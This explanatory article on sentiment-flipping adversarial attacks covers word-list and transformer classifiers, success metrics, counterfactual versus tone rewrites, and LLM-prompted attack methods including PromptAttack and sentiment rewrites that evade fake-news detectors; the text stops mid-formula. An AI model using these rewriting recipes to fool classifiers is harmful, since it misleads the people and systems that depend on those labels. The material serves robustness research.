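# Sentiment-flipping attacks on text classifiers: rewriting a text with a language model so that its polarity changes and its meaning stays

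## Sentiment classifiers and adversarial rewording

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a text, usually as positive, negative or neutral. Companies run these classifiers on product reviews and social media posts, and traders and finance researchers run them on news and earnings announcements. The label is an estimate of the text's polarity, the sentiment a human reader would find in it. The label can differ from the polarity by accident, and people can also cause a mismatch on purpose. In a sentiment-flipping attack, someone rewords a text until a particular classifier, called the target classifier, changes its label, while the text keeps its facts or even its opinion. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, can now do the rewording on request.

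### How a review gets its label

The simplest classifiers are word lists. VADER (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014), a list for social media posts, contains just over 7,500 words, abbreviations and emoticons. Ten people rated each entry from −4 to +4, and the average became its score. "Good" scores 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. A few rules then adjust the scores for context. A negation shortly before a word reverses the sign of the word's score and shrinks it slightly. If a text contains "but", the rules halve the scores before it and multiply those after it by 1.5.

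In the review "The cast is great, but the script is horrible," only "great" and "horrible" carry a score. The program in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, multiplies the 3.1 for "great" by 0.5 and the −2.5 for "horrible" by 1.5, which gives a total of 1.55 − 3.75 = −2.2. It then converts the total s to a value between −1 and 1 with the formula s / √(s² + 15), so the review scores −0.49.

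The review's label depends on the cut-offs applied to that score. Hutto and Gilbert set theirs at −0.05 and +0.05, which makes the review negative. The page *About the Scoring* in VADER's documentation gives −0.5 and +0.5, which makes it neutral.

A text's margin is its distance from the boundary where its label would change. With the first pair of cut-offs, the review has a seemingly large margin of 0.44, but changing one word flips its label. If "but" is replaced with "and", the "but" rule no longer applies, the total becomes 3.1 − 2.5 = 0.6, the score becomes 0.15, and the label becomes positive. A human reader still sees a mixed review of a film with a bad script.

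Small transformer models do not use the list. A transformer is a neural network that represents each word by numbers that depend on the words around it. BERT, the best-known small one, was trained to guess hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles totalling more than three billion words. *FinBERT* (Araci, 2019) adapted it to finance. Araci continued its training on 46,143 Reuters articles, added a final layer that outputs a likelihood for each of the three labels, and trained the result on 3,101 labelled sentences from the Financial PhraseBank. Sixteen people with a background in finance or business had labelled those sentences by the effect they expected on the company's share price. FinBERT's labels matched theirs on 86% of all sentences, and on 97% of the sentences where the annotators were unanimous. Its most common errors were in arithmetic, such as labelling a fall in losses from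 €2.2 million to €0.3 million as negative.

A general LLM needs no labelled sentences at all. The user writes a prompt asking whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, and the model answers. Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, compared all three approaches on the 2,264 PhraseBank sentences with unanimous labels. Some of their results, in per cent:

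| Classifier | Kind | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | word list | 57.1 | 48.7 |
| Loughran–McDonald | word list for finance | 64.3 | 51.2 |
| FinBERT-Tone | small transformer | 91.7 | 89.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | prompted LLM | 92.1 | 90.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | prompted LLM | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| FinBERT | small transformer | 97.2 | 96.3 |

Accuracy is the share of texts that are labeled correctly. For each class, precision is the share of texts given its label that belong to it, and recall is the share of texts belonging to it that are given its label. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

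About 61% of these sentences are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would reach 61% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 25%. VADER's accuracy is below 61%, which is a reason to be wary of using a social media word list on company news.

FinBERT leads at the bottom of the table partly because Araci trained it on sentences from the same collection. Bisharat and Hean consider the comparison between FinBERT-Tone and Qwen more informative, and that gap is not statistically significant. Other studies give small models more support. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) reports that BERT-type models trained on labelled examples beat prompted LLMs in Turkish. A survey, *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), reports that small models also do better on texts about software engineering once there are enough labels, although LLMs lead when labelled data are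 scarce. Small models are therefore still worth using, and attacks on them are still worth studying.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong although a person would not. For text, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write the requirement as two conditions on an original X and an altered version X′:

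F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

Here F is the target classifier, Sim is a measure of how similar two texts are, and ε is the lowest similarity that the attacker accepts. The classifier's label has to change while the text stays close to the original. They also require that people still give the text its original label, that it mean the same, and that it read naturally. The formula only approximates these three requirements.

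Preserving meaning is especially important in attacks on sentiment classifiers. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of changing "the movie is great" to "the movie is awful". This changes the classifier's label, but it doesn't count as a successful attack because the opinion has changed and the new label is correct. Attacks on images rarely have this problem, since faint noise doesn't change what a person sees in a photograph. Words can't be altered by such small amounts. As the AI researcher Stephen Merity told VentureBeat in 2019, nobody can ask for "10% more of the word 'dog'" in a sentence. How much a wording can change before its meaning changes is disputed.

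Some adversarial examples are tiny. Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, show a review of the film *Stuart Little 2* that a classifier labelled positive with 83% confidence. Changing "without" to "wlthout", with an l in place of the i, made it negative with 74% confidence. With only two labels the boundary lies at 50%, so a margin of 33 points disappeared with one letter. (Despite the paper's title, its five target classifiers are BERT and similar small transformers.)

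### What the attacker sees, and how often

Attacks differ most in what the attacker can learn from the target classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can compute gradients, which show how strongly each part of the input pushes the output up or down. Without that access, the attacker can only submit texts and read the replies. A reply sometimes includes a score, but often it is only a label, as when an LLM answers a prompt with "negative".

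Changing the ending of the earlier review to "but the script sucks" moves its final VADER score from −0.49 to −0.18, because VADER gives "sucks" −1.5. An attacker who sees scores learns that this edit covered most of the distance to the boundary at −0.05 and will keep it. An attacker who sees only labels gets "negative" both times and can't tell whether the edit moved the score toward the boundary. Xu and colleagues consider the label-only case more realistic.

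The usual names for an attacker's access are imprecise. "Black-box" covers both attackers who see the classifier's scores and those who see only its labels. Xu and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who has full access while training a tool and none afterwards. Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, lists an attacker's knowledge separately from capabilities such as query access, which is safer.

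Each submitted text is a query, and the query budget is the number of queries an attacker can make to attack one text. The budget matters because an outsider may not be able to send hundreds of near-identical texts to a live system. The score-based word-swapping attack of Jin and colleagues averaged 166 queries against BERT for one-sentence film reviews and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words. In the tests by Vitorino and colleagues, an attack that replaced whole words needed 85 to 135 queries, depending on the classifier, and one that inserted typing errors needed 339 to 381. A third attack, which drew its replacements from a fixed checklist, needed only about two queries but changed the label of just 10% to 40% of the reviews. Every success rate they report is a multiple of ten, which suggests a very small sample, so the differences in query counts are more trustworthy than the exact success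 rates.

Label-only attacks used to need larger budgets than other attacks. *LBA* (2026) introduces one for low budgets. It samples from the possible changes to a text because their number grows very quickly with the text's length. It outperformed earlier label-only attacks on six language models and four datasets.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the attack met its goal. Researchers usually attack only the texts that the classifier first got right. Accuracy under attack is the share of all texts that the classifier still gets right after the attack.

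If a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and an attack flips 45 of those 90, the attack's success rate is 45/90, or 50%. The classifier is still right on the other 45, so its accuracy under attack is 45%. The ten reviews it got wrong before the attack lower its accuracy but do not enter the success rate. Dividing by all 100 reviews would give a success rate of 45%, and also counting the ten original errors as successes would give 55%. Success rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers calculate them the same way.

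Jin and colleagues' attack reduced BERT's accuracy on one-sentence film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, a success rate of (86.0 − 11.5) / 86.0, or 87%.

Neither number measures the quality of the altered texts, and a success rate means little without the rules those texts had to meet. Xu and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which success rates fell by more than 70 percentage points under stricter rules on meaning and grammar.

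### History: from word swaps to LLM rewriters

In 2019 the standard attack changed single words. TextFooler, Jin and colleagues' method, deleted each word of a text in turn to see which deletions moved the classifier's score most. In that order, it tried up to 50 near-synonyms for each word, keeping those that left the sentence's embedding (the list of numbers by which a model represents a text) close to the original, and stopped when the label changed. Changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully" was enough to flip the label of one review. On film reviews the attack altered about 17% of the words. Altering the same share of words at random lowered BERT's accuracy only to 68%, so most of the attack's effect came from choosing which words to change. In a check on 100 reviews, human labels for the original and the altered text agreed 92% of the time.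 Some of the reviews whose labels differed may have changed polarity for people too.

Next, in 2019, researchers from IBM, Amazon and the University of Texas tried paraphrases of whole sentences as well as replacements for single words. In an example that VentureBeat reported, a product review praised prices cheaper than those of "the big name conglomerates out there". Rewording this as "The price is cheaper than some of the big names below" moved the label from 100% positive to 100% negative, so a classifier's confidence is a poor guide to how much rewording its label will survive. *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling* (Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni, 2020) describes an attack in which BERT itself rewrites the text, repeatedly blanking out random words and sampling replacements. Under a loose similarity rule, this cut a classifier's accuracy on film reviews from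 86% to 27%, compared with 39% for TextFooler. Under a strict rule, both methods left accuracy at about 60%. Some of the attack's success came from rewrites that changed the meaning. "Even better than the first one!" became "even better, the first two!", and a 34–31 victory in a football report became 21–22.

These rewriters also had to be trained for the task. The 2020 method needed a separate language model for every class in every dataset. At IBM, Xu and colleagues trained a generator on some 400,000 Yelp reviews while it was connected to the target classifier. Their first version learned to attack mostly in one direction, for instance from positive to negative. A ready-made paraphrasing model performed poorly when they applied it to Yelp reviews. Once trained, their generator produced examples about ten times faster than the best existing attacks and needed no further queries.

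With a general LLM, an attacker no longer needs labelled data, a copy of the target classifier or a special attack model. They can paste in a review, ask for a version that sounds warmer and reports the same faults, and get back a fluent rewrite of the whole text. The same model can do this for other kinds of text, such as a company's quarterly results. The attacker still has to query the target classifier to find out whether the label changed, and someone still has to check that the rewrite includes all the faults.

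## What it means to change polarity and keep meaning

People call three kinds of rewrite a "sentiment flip", and a changed label means something different for each. Given the negative review "The film lasts three hours, and the script is horrible," a label-preserving rewrite puts the same facts and opinion into other words. A tone rewrite keeps the stated facts but changes the emotional tone. A counterfactual edit reverses the opinion, usually with as small a change as possible.

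| Kind of rewrite | Example | What the label should do |
|---|---|---|
| Label-preserving rewrite | "The film is three hours long, and its script is dreadful." | Stay negative |
| Tone rewrite | "The film gives its audience three full hours, and the script could use some polish." | Depends on what the label is for |
| Counterfactual edit | "The film lasts three hours, and the script is wonderful." | Become positive |

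An LLM asked for a warmer version that reports the same faults will usually produce a tone rewrite. The script in the example still has a fault, but a less serious one than "horrible" implied.

Researchers often define counterfactuals by the classifier's response instead of the reader's. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, define one as the version of a text that changes the LLM's output with the fewest edits. Their example changes "This item is neither affordable, nor of good quality" to say that the item is both. This also reverses the opinion for a reader, so the example fits both definitions. In the film review, replacing "but" with "and" moved VADER's label from negative to positive but left a reader's view of the film unchanged. That edit is a counterfactual by Tan and colleagues' definition, but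 not in the stricter sense, which requires the opinion to reverse for a reader.

### Four outcomes

Evaluating a rewrite means checking whether readers see a different polarity and whether the classifier gives a different label. Combining the two answers gives four possible outcomes.

| | The label stays the same | The label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Readers see the same polarity | Robust | Fooled |
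| Readers see a different polarity | Insensitive | Correct |

Swapping "but" for "and" is a case of "fooled". Xu and colleagues' example, in which "great" becomes "awful" and the classifier changes its label to match, is a case of "correct". VADER also provides a case of "insensitive". It scores "The film was great" at 0.62 and the negative review "The film was anything but great" higher, at 0.77. This happens because its "but" rule raises the score of "great" and it has no rule for the phrase "anything but".

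Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give formal definitions of the two kinds of error. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for a text x, and O(x) the true label, the one a human would give. For an original x that the classifier labelled correctly and an altered version x′:

- x′ is a fickle adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and O(x′) = O(x). The classifier is fooled.
- x′ is an obstinate adversarial example if f(x′) = f(x) and O(x′) ≠ O(x). The classifier is insensitive.

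One of their examples is a pair of questions about the difference between analog and digital systems, which a BERT model correctly labelled as duplicates. Changing "digital" to "digitized" in one question made the model label them as different, with 92% confidence. Changing "difference" to "sameness" reversed the question's meaning, but the model still labelled the pair as duplicates, with 98% confidence.

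The table is reliable only if the classifier labelled the original correctly. If it labelled a negative review positive and then labelled a faithful rewrite negative, the label changed without a change in polarity, but the rewrite corrected a mistake. The table also misses some cases when there is a third label. A rewrite might move a text from negative to neutral for readers while the classifier's label moves from negative to positive. Both the polarity and the label have then changed, but the classifier is still wrong. Chen and colleagues begin with a general condition that covers every case, f(x′) ≠ O(x′), which means that the classifier's label for the rewrite differs from the correct one.

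The classifier's labels show whether its prediction changed, but readers have to judge whether the rewrite changed the polarity. Suppose a rewriter produces new versions of 100 correctly labelled reviews, and the label changes on 60 of them. Readers find that 25 of the 100 rewrites changed the polarity, and that 20 of those 25 are among the 60. The classifier was therefore wrong on 40 of the 60 rewrites whose label changed and right on the other 20. Its error rate is 53% (40/75) on the rewrites that kept their polarity and 20% (5/25) on those that reversed it, and neither rate can be calculated from the 60% flip rate alone.

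### Hard cases

**A loss that narrowed.** "The operating loss narrowed to €0.3 million from €2.2 million" and "The operating loss fell to €0.3 million from €2.2 million" state the same facts, and most readers of business news would take both as good news. Changing one verb for the other is a label-preserving rewrite. If a classifier changes its label, it is fooled, presumably because "fell" usually goes with sales and profits. (Replacing "loss" with "profit" in the second sentence gives a counterfactual edit, a swap that researchers have tried on FinBERT.)

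Even here, the polarity depends on what the reader is asked to judge. The people who labelled FinBERT's training sentences judged the expected effect on the share price. By that standard, a loss of €0.3 million is bad news if investors were expecting a profit, whichever verb the company uses to report it. A definition of polarity "as a human reader takes it" therefore needs to state what question the reader was answering. Rewriting the sentence as "The company lost €0.3 million" changes its meaning as well as its tone, because it leaves out the earlier loss that made the news good.

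Beef that is 75% lean is 25% fat. In 1988 the consumer researchers Irwin Levin and Gary Gaeth found that people rated ground beef more favourably after reading "75% lean" than after reading "25% fat", though the gap shrank once people had tasted the meat. Psychologists call this a framing effect, in which two descriptions of the same fact lead people to different judgements.

Replacing "75% lean" with "25% fat" is a tone rewrite, though it adds no emotional word, and where it belongs in the table depends on what the label is for. If the label is meant to estimate how readers will react, a classifier that changes its label is correct, because the reaction has changed. If the label is meant to record whether the writer praised or criticised the beef, both texts are neutral, and a classifier that calls one positive and the other negative is wrong. The tasting result makes the first kind of label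 less stable, since the size of the change in reaction depends on what else readers know about the meat.

In *Inducing Positive Perspectives with Text Reframing*, Ziems, Li and colleagues (2022) aimed to make negative texts more positive without contradicting them. They paid crowdworkers to rewrite tweets with the hashtag #stressed, which gave 8,349 pairs of original and rewritten tweets. They sorted the rewrites into six strategies from positive psychology, including optimism, thankfulness and neutralizing. In their example of neutralizing, "terrible" customer service at Wendy's becomes customer service that "could use some improvement".

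Suppose a rewriter changes "The service was terrible" to "The service could certainly use some improvement." The sentences don't contradict each other, but they differ in meaning. The original implies the rewrite, because terrible service could use some improvement. The rewrite doesn't imply the original, because quite good service could also use some improvement. Two sentences are true paraphrases only if each implies the other. The absence of a contradiction is a much weaker condition, and a rewriter can meet it by toning down a criticism until little of it remains.

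Some of Ziems and colleagues' other reframes lose less of the meaning. They contrast two ways of making "this was a bland dish" more positive. Replacing "bland" with "tasty" changes the conditions under which the sentence is true. "I've made dishes that are much tastier than this one" does not, and it still lets the reader infer that the dish disappointed. A reader who draws that inference would consider the review negative, but a classifier that reacts to "much tastier" may not label it negative, and that case would belong under "fooled".

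The complaint about Wendy's is harder to classify, since some readers will take the softened version as mildly negative and others as neutral. Ziems and colleagues expected the polarity to change, since they asked the crowdworkers to score how positive each text was before and after rewriting. Making a text more positive also seems to make its meaning harder to keep. Human raters scored GPT-3's reframes higher for positivity than those of a smaller model trained on the pairs (4.17 against 3.81), but lower for preserving meaning (3.73 against 4.13).

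In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) ask GPT-4o to make the smallest change that will "flip the sentiment while preserving the structure and meaning as much as possible". For the input "I love this movie", they give "I dislike this movie" as a suitable answer. This edit preserves the sentence structure and the topic but, by any ordinary standard, not the meaning.

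They made this choice because they train a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, from very few labelled texts, and pairs of texts on opposite sides of the teacher's decision boundary are especially informative. With eight training texts from Amazon reviews, the student reached 67.1% accuracy when all eight were originals and 75.8% when four were originals and four were their counterfactual edits. Training on such pairs only makes sense if the label of an edited text ought to change, and they do give it the opposite label.

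The method uses an edit only if the teacher's label changes. This check doesn't distinguish an edit that changes the text's true label from one that fools the teacher. If GPT-4o followed the request to keep the meaning and returned a rewrite that kept the text's true label but fooled the teacher, the rewrite would pass, and the student would train on a wrong label. The method is safe to the extent that GPT-4o ignores that request and follows the example in the prompt.

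Hamman and colleagues use nearly the same instruction for a different task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The model answer turns "She is going to the store" into "She is go to the store". The instruction is coherent here because the label should change and the meaning survives. Sentiment is part of a text's meaning, so in sentiment classification the requirements to flip the label and keep the meaning conflict.

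### Is sentiment a style?

The conflict between changing a text's polarity and keeping its meaning predates LLMs. It goes back to research on text style transfer, which means rewriting a text in a different style while keeping its content. For some styles the task is easy to understand. A formal "Please, let us know of your needs" can become "What do you want?", and the request stays the same. Researchers then applied the same methods to sentiment, treating "positive" and "negative" as two styles, partly because rated reviews online provided plenty of data.

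Mukherjee, Kasner and Dušek (2023), in *Balancing the Style-Content Trade-Off in Sentiment Transfer Using Polarity-Aware Denoising*, define content as whatever remains once the sentiment is removed. They aim to reverse the sentiment while keeping this "sentiment-independent" content, as when "The food was tasteless" becomes "The food was delicious". The usual automatic measures of content compare the words of the two sentences, so they penalise the change the researcher wants. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore mask the polarity words before comparing. For one of their best models, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale of 0 to 100, from 11.8 to 25.4.

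Many instructions to human and machine raters rely on this definition. Annotators for *Learning to Generate Multiple Style Transfer Outputs for an Input Sentence* (2020) had to count "This is very terrible movie" as similar in content to "This is a great movie!" A prompt in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) tells an LLM to rate content preservation from 1 to 5 and to "ignore any differences in sentiment". Under rules like these, a sentence that completely reverses the original opinion can get close to full marks for content. In a small test in *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?* (Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek, 2024), people gave reversed English sentences between 4.78 and 4.98 out of 5.

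*Text Style Transfer* (2024), an introductory overview, reports that some methods separate sentiment from content by assuming that each word carries either style or content, never both. "Delicious" fits that assumption fairly well, but "burnt" doesn't, because it tells the reader both what happened to the crust and that the meal was bad.

The objection to the whole approach is that reversing the sentiment of a sentence changes what it means, so sentiment can't be a style. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2018), in *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?*, argue this with the sentences "this place has great candy" and "this place has awful candy". Most people would say that these have the same style and different meanings. Anyone who calls sentiment a style has to choose between two accounts of them:

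- The style depends on the meaning. Then nobody can change one and keep the other, and the task makes no sense.
- The style is independent of the meaning. Then "this place has candy" must be the whole meaning, and "great" must be pure style.

Tikhonov and Yamshchikov point out some odd consequences of the second account. If "this place has candy" is all that counts as meaning, then "this place has cotton candy", which is neutral in style, is as faithful to "this place has great candy" as any other sentence about candy there. A system that adds a score for meaning to a score for style might prefer it to "that fella sells awful caramels", which has the right sentiment but wording further from the original. They propose a stricter test for a style: it must be possible to express any relevant information in it. Formality passes this test, but sentiment fails because nobody can express the information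 that the candy is awful as praise, at least without irony.

In the survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021) argue that if a sentence's sentiment is a function of its content, trying to change one and keep the other is contradictory. Their example is "this restaurant has awesome pizza" and "this restaurant has awful pizza". They still include sentiment in their list of styles "for convenience", since so many researchers have worked on it. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), an earlier review, also says it is arguable whether sentiment is a style, but notes that most existing methods can be applied to any labelled texts. That is a good practical reason to keep using the methods on sentiment, but it doesn't show whether the meaning stays the same.

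There is a better reply, which is that "content" lumps together things that a writer can hold fixed separately. Ziems and colleagues already separate content from meaning: on their account, swapping "bland" for "tasty" keeps the content that doesn't depend on sentiment and still changes the meaning. For reviews it helps to go one step further and separate the facts, the evaluation and the tone. In "this restaurant has awful pizza", the fact is that the restaurant serves pizza, the evaluation is that the pizza is bad, and the tone is blunt. The writer can then change one at a time:

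- Reverse the evaluation: "This restaurant has awesome pizza."
- Change the tone: "Bless them, they try so hard, and the pizza is awful."
- Change the fact: "This restaurant has awful pasta."

Someone who asks for a text's sentiment to be flipped and its content kept may want a counterfactual edit, which reverses the evaluation and keeps the facts, or a tone rewrite, which changes the tone and keeps both the facts and the evaluation. Both are possible, because neither requires the evaluation to be reversed and kept at the same time.

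Tone, evaluation and facts can't always be separated, though. Words such as "awful" express both tone and evaluation, which is why the softened complaint about Wendy's lost some of its criticism along with its harshness. Facts and evaluation also overlap. Troiano and colleagues describe an edit that turns "my son enjoyed the delicious pizza" into "my son hated the delicious pizza", which reverses the attitude but sounds strange because "delicious" is still there. A review that reports a burnt crust and an hour's wait is also hard to flip, because polite wording can't turn those facts into praise.

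Company results are an extreme case. "Sales fell 12%" contains no opinion word to reverse. Its polarity comes from the fact and from what investors want, so the only counterfactual edit is a false report, such as "Sales rose 12%". A rewriter who has to keep the facts can change only the tone, order and emphasis. Film reviews contain explicit verdicts and allow all three kinds of rewrite, which may be why the dispute about style transfer developed around reviews.

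Troiano and colleagues also describe a looser standard, from a 2018 system by other researchers, that keeps the writer's intent, such as voicing a criticism, and lets the content vary. For sentiment, whether the intent stays the same depends on how it is described. Both pizza sentences share the intent "to review the pizza", but they have opposite intents if the negative one is described as meant "to warn people off the pizza".

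### From a changed label to a mistake

Most claims that rewording has broken a classifier rest on one short argument:

1. The rewrite keeps the meaning of the original.
2. The correct label of a text depends only on its meaning.
3. The classifier gave the rewrite a different label.
4. Therefore the classifier made a mistake.

The argument is nearly valid. By premises 1 and 2, the two texts have the same correct label, and by premise 3 the classifier gave them different labels, so at least one of its labels is wrong. The wrong label could be the original's, so researchers rule this out by attacking only texts that the classifier labeled correctly before the rewrite. The premises are still open to dispute.

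The claim that a rewrite keeps the original meaning has to be checked for each rewrite, and it is often false or unclear. Even a synonym can change the meaning. Chen and colleagues point out that replacing "race" with "competition" in "the whole race of human kind" changes what the phrase describes. They add that in earlier human evaluations, most texts altered with synonyms kept their meaning and label.

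Generated rewrites can be much worse at keeping the original sentiment. Xu and colleagues checked whether the output of several versions of their generator agreed in sentiment with the original. For an early version, the sentiment agreed in 12% of cases, disagreed in 8% and was unclear in 80%. They then trained the generator to aim for a 60/40 split between the wrong label and the right one instead of complete confidence in the wrong one, because rewrites that flip a classifier with great confidence tend to be real reversals of opinion. They also adjusted the embeddings to move apart opposites such as "cheap" and "pricey", which normally lie close together, and had the generator copy the less important words straight from the original. After these changes, the sentiment agreed in 68% of cases, disagreed in 2% and was still unclear in 30%. Nothing can be concluded about the classifier from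 its label for a text whose sentiment is unclear.

The argument can also fail because "meaning" is ambiguous. Suppose an experimenter borrows the rating prompt from style transfer, which tells the judge to ignore differences in sentiment. The judge will then rate "This is very terrible movie" as preserving the content of "This is a great movie!". If the experimenter reports that "the meaning was preserved", the first premise is true only if meaning excludes sentiment, while the second is plausible only if meaning includes it. The conclusion then doesn't follow, and the supposed mistake is a correct label for a reversed opinion. Readers need to know what the judge was told to ignore before they can interpret a high success rate.

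**Whether meaning alone determines the correct label** depends on what the label is for. If a shop wants to know whether a customer was satisfied, a complaint and a politer wording of it should get the same label. Meaning is enough in this case, provided that it includes the customer's evaluation. But if a company wants to predict how readers will react to an announcement, a label that changes with the tone may be correct, because Levin and Gaeth's beef study shows that readers can react differently to wordings that state the same fact.

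Polarity can also depend on context. Troiano and colleagues note that "What a clever idea!" is sarcastic if it follows a dull remark. A classifier given only that sentence can't determine whether it is praise or mockery. A single sentence therefore doesn't always have one correct label, though this matters less in rewriting experiments, where the original and the rewrite normally appear in the same context.

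A changed label can reflect a tiny change in score. VADER's score of −0.49 for the mixed film review is just inside the neutral range under one of the two published pairs of cut-offs, so a rewrite that moved it to −0.51 would "flip" the label. Human readers disagree on such texts too. FinBERT did much better on the sentences on which its annotators were unanimous than on the whole set, which suggests that many of its apparent errors fall where people differ. A change from positive to negative on a text with a clear polarity is much better evidence of a mistake than a change from neutral to negative on a borderline one. If the target classifier is an LLM that samples its answers, it may even give different labels to the same text. Submitting the original several times is an easy way to estimate how often this happens.

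The argument applies to label-preserving rewrites as long as readers have confirmed that the polarity is clear and unchanged. It applies to tone rewrites only when the classifier's stated purpose is to report facts or opinions regardless of tone. For counterfactual edits, it fails at the first premise. A different argument applies to them, which is that the classifier made a mistake because its label stayed the same when the opinion reversed.

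A classifier should keep its label when a rewrite preserves the meaning and change it when the meaning changes, but getting better at one can make it worse at the other. Chen and colleagues trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using SAFER, a method that randomly swaps words for synonyms during training so that the model learns to keep its label. For BERT, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 37% to 11%, but the success rate of attacks that replaced one word with its opposite rose from 57% to 63%. For RoBERTa, a similar model, the first rate fell from 31% to 10% and the second rose from 56% to 67%. The models had learned to keep their label even in some cases where the new words should have changed it. Chen and colleagues didn't test sentiment classifiers, so the size of the effect on reviews is unknown.

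## How a language model is prompted to produce a flip

The prompt specifies what kind of rewrite the LLM should produce, so it largely determines whether a changed label counts as a classifier error. The simplest prompt is a single instruction about tone. More elaborate methods list the permitted edits, generate many versions and pick one, or query the target classifier after every attempt.

### One instruction

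Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, attacked programs that label news articles as real or fake. Their prompt tells an LLM to rewrite an article with positive, negative or neutral sentiment and adds "but do not change any facts!" It also tells the LLM not to summarise or expand the article, since a summary can omit an inconvenient figure and an expansion can add a new claim. They ran the prompt once per sentiment, producing three rewrites of each article.

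Suppose a company reports: "Sales fell 12% to €44 million from €50 million, and we closed two of our nine shops." An LLM might return these versions:

- Positive: "We achieved sales of €44 million, compared with €50 million before, and now focus on our seven strongest shops."
- Neutral: "Sales were €44 million, down 12% from €50 million, and we now run seven shops instead of nine."
- Negative: "Sales slumped 12% to just €44 million from €50 million, and we were forced to shut two of our nine shops."

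The neutral version is faithful. The other two keep both sales totals, but the positive one drops the 12% fall, and each adds a claim. "Strongest" implies that the company closed its two weakest shops, and "forced" implies that it had no choice. A model can change the facts even when told not to, so somebody has to check the result. Tahmasebi and colleagues checked their rewrites by hand. They averaged their other experiments over ten runs but ran the sentiment attacks only once, because writing and checking the long rewrites took so long.

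The prompt does not depend on the target classifier, so the attacker does not need to see its internals or scores. One query per version is enough to check whether the label changed. However, the language model gets no guidance about what the classifier reacts to, so the method works only if the label depends on tone in a fairly general way. It did here, as the detectors tended to classify neutral articles as real.

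### A list of what to change

Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, used counterfactual edits to test whether LLMs notice when a message's sentiment reverses. The messages came from two WhatsApp health groups for young people in Nairobi, who mix English, Swahili and the local slang Sheng.

Some messages needed a change to only one word, or part of one, to flip the sentiment. For example, "Napenda wazo lako" ("I like your idea") became "Sipendi wazo lako" ("I dislike your idea"). Others had to be rewritten throughout. A message meaning "Just tell me to stop embarrassing you" became one meaning "Just say it, so I continue praising you".

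To help with the harder cases, the prompt lists the things that carry sentiment, including negation, tone, emoji and key phrases. This is useful because a text often expresses its sentiment more than once. In "Three hours long, and the script is horrible :(", both "horrible" and the sad face are negative. A rewriter that changes only the word produces "the script is wonderful :(", which readers may take as sarcasm or a typo. The list points the rewriter to both the word and the face.

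GPT-4 writes three versions of a message with the sentiment reversed, and a second prompt asks it to choose the best by criteria such as plausibility, fluency and fit with the context. The starting set was 1,547 messages that two Kenyan annotators had both labelled positive or both labelled negative. This removes many of the borderline cases, in which a changed label is weak evidence of a flip.

The weak point is the choice among the three versions, which Ochieng and colleagues did not validate separately. The same model writes the candidates and picks the winner, so a mistake it makes in writing, such as misreading slang, may well recur when it chooses. The prompt also asks for a reversed sentiment with the same meaning, the same contradictory request that Hamman and colleagues made of GPT-4o. In both cases, the examples make clear what the rewriter should actually do.

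### PromptAttack

Neither of these prompts mentions the classifier's answer. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, built one that does. Their method, PromptAttack, uses the same LLM as rewriter and target classifier. The prompt has three parts:

1. **The original input.** This is the text and its correct label, for example a film review and the word "negative".
2. **The goal.** The LLM has to write a new sentence that keeps the meaning and that should nevertheless get a different label, here "positive".
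3. **The guidance.** This is one permitted kind of edit, followed by an instruction to return only the new sentence.

There are nine kinds of edit:

| Level | Permitted edits |
|---|---|
| Character | Misspell up to two words; change up to two letters; add up to two stray characters at the end |
| Word | Replace up to two words with synonyms; delete up to two words that add no meaning; add up to two neutral words |
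| Sentence | Add a meaningless handle such as "@fasuv3"; paraphrase the sentence; change its syntax |

Small edits were often enough to mislead GPT-3.5. It gave a positive label to a review that called a film "corny, schmaltzy and predictable" but still "kind of heartwarming". Adding the handle "@kjdjq2" after those words changed the label to negative. Another review complained that a film felt as long as the Iditarod, a dog-sled race that lasts for days. Replacing "just" with "simply" in "this just felt like it did" changed its label to positive.

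Other successes are more doubtful. One review read "it's not silly fun unless you enjoy really bad movies", and the attack changed one letter, turning "bad" into "sad". A film for people who enjoy sad movies is not obviously a bad film, so the new label may be partly right. Xu, Kong and colleagues also found that adding ":)" could fool GPT-3.5. Under their rules, a smiley counts as two stray characters, but Ochieng and colleagues list emoji among the things that carry sentiment. A reader may well take a complaint less seriously if a smiley follows it.

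PromptAttack has a filter for rewrites that stray too far. It accepts a rewrite x′ of a text x only if

h_word(x, x′) ≤ τ₁ and h_BERT(x, x′) ≥ τ₂

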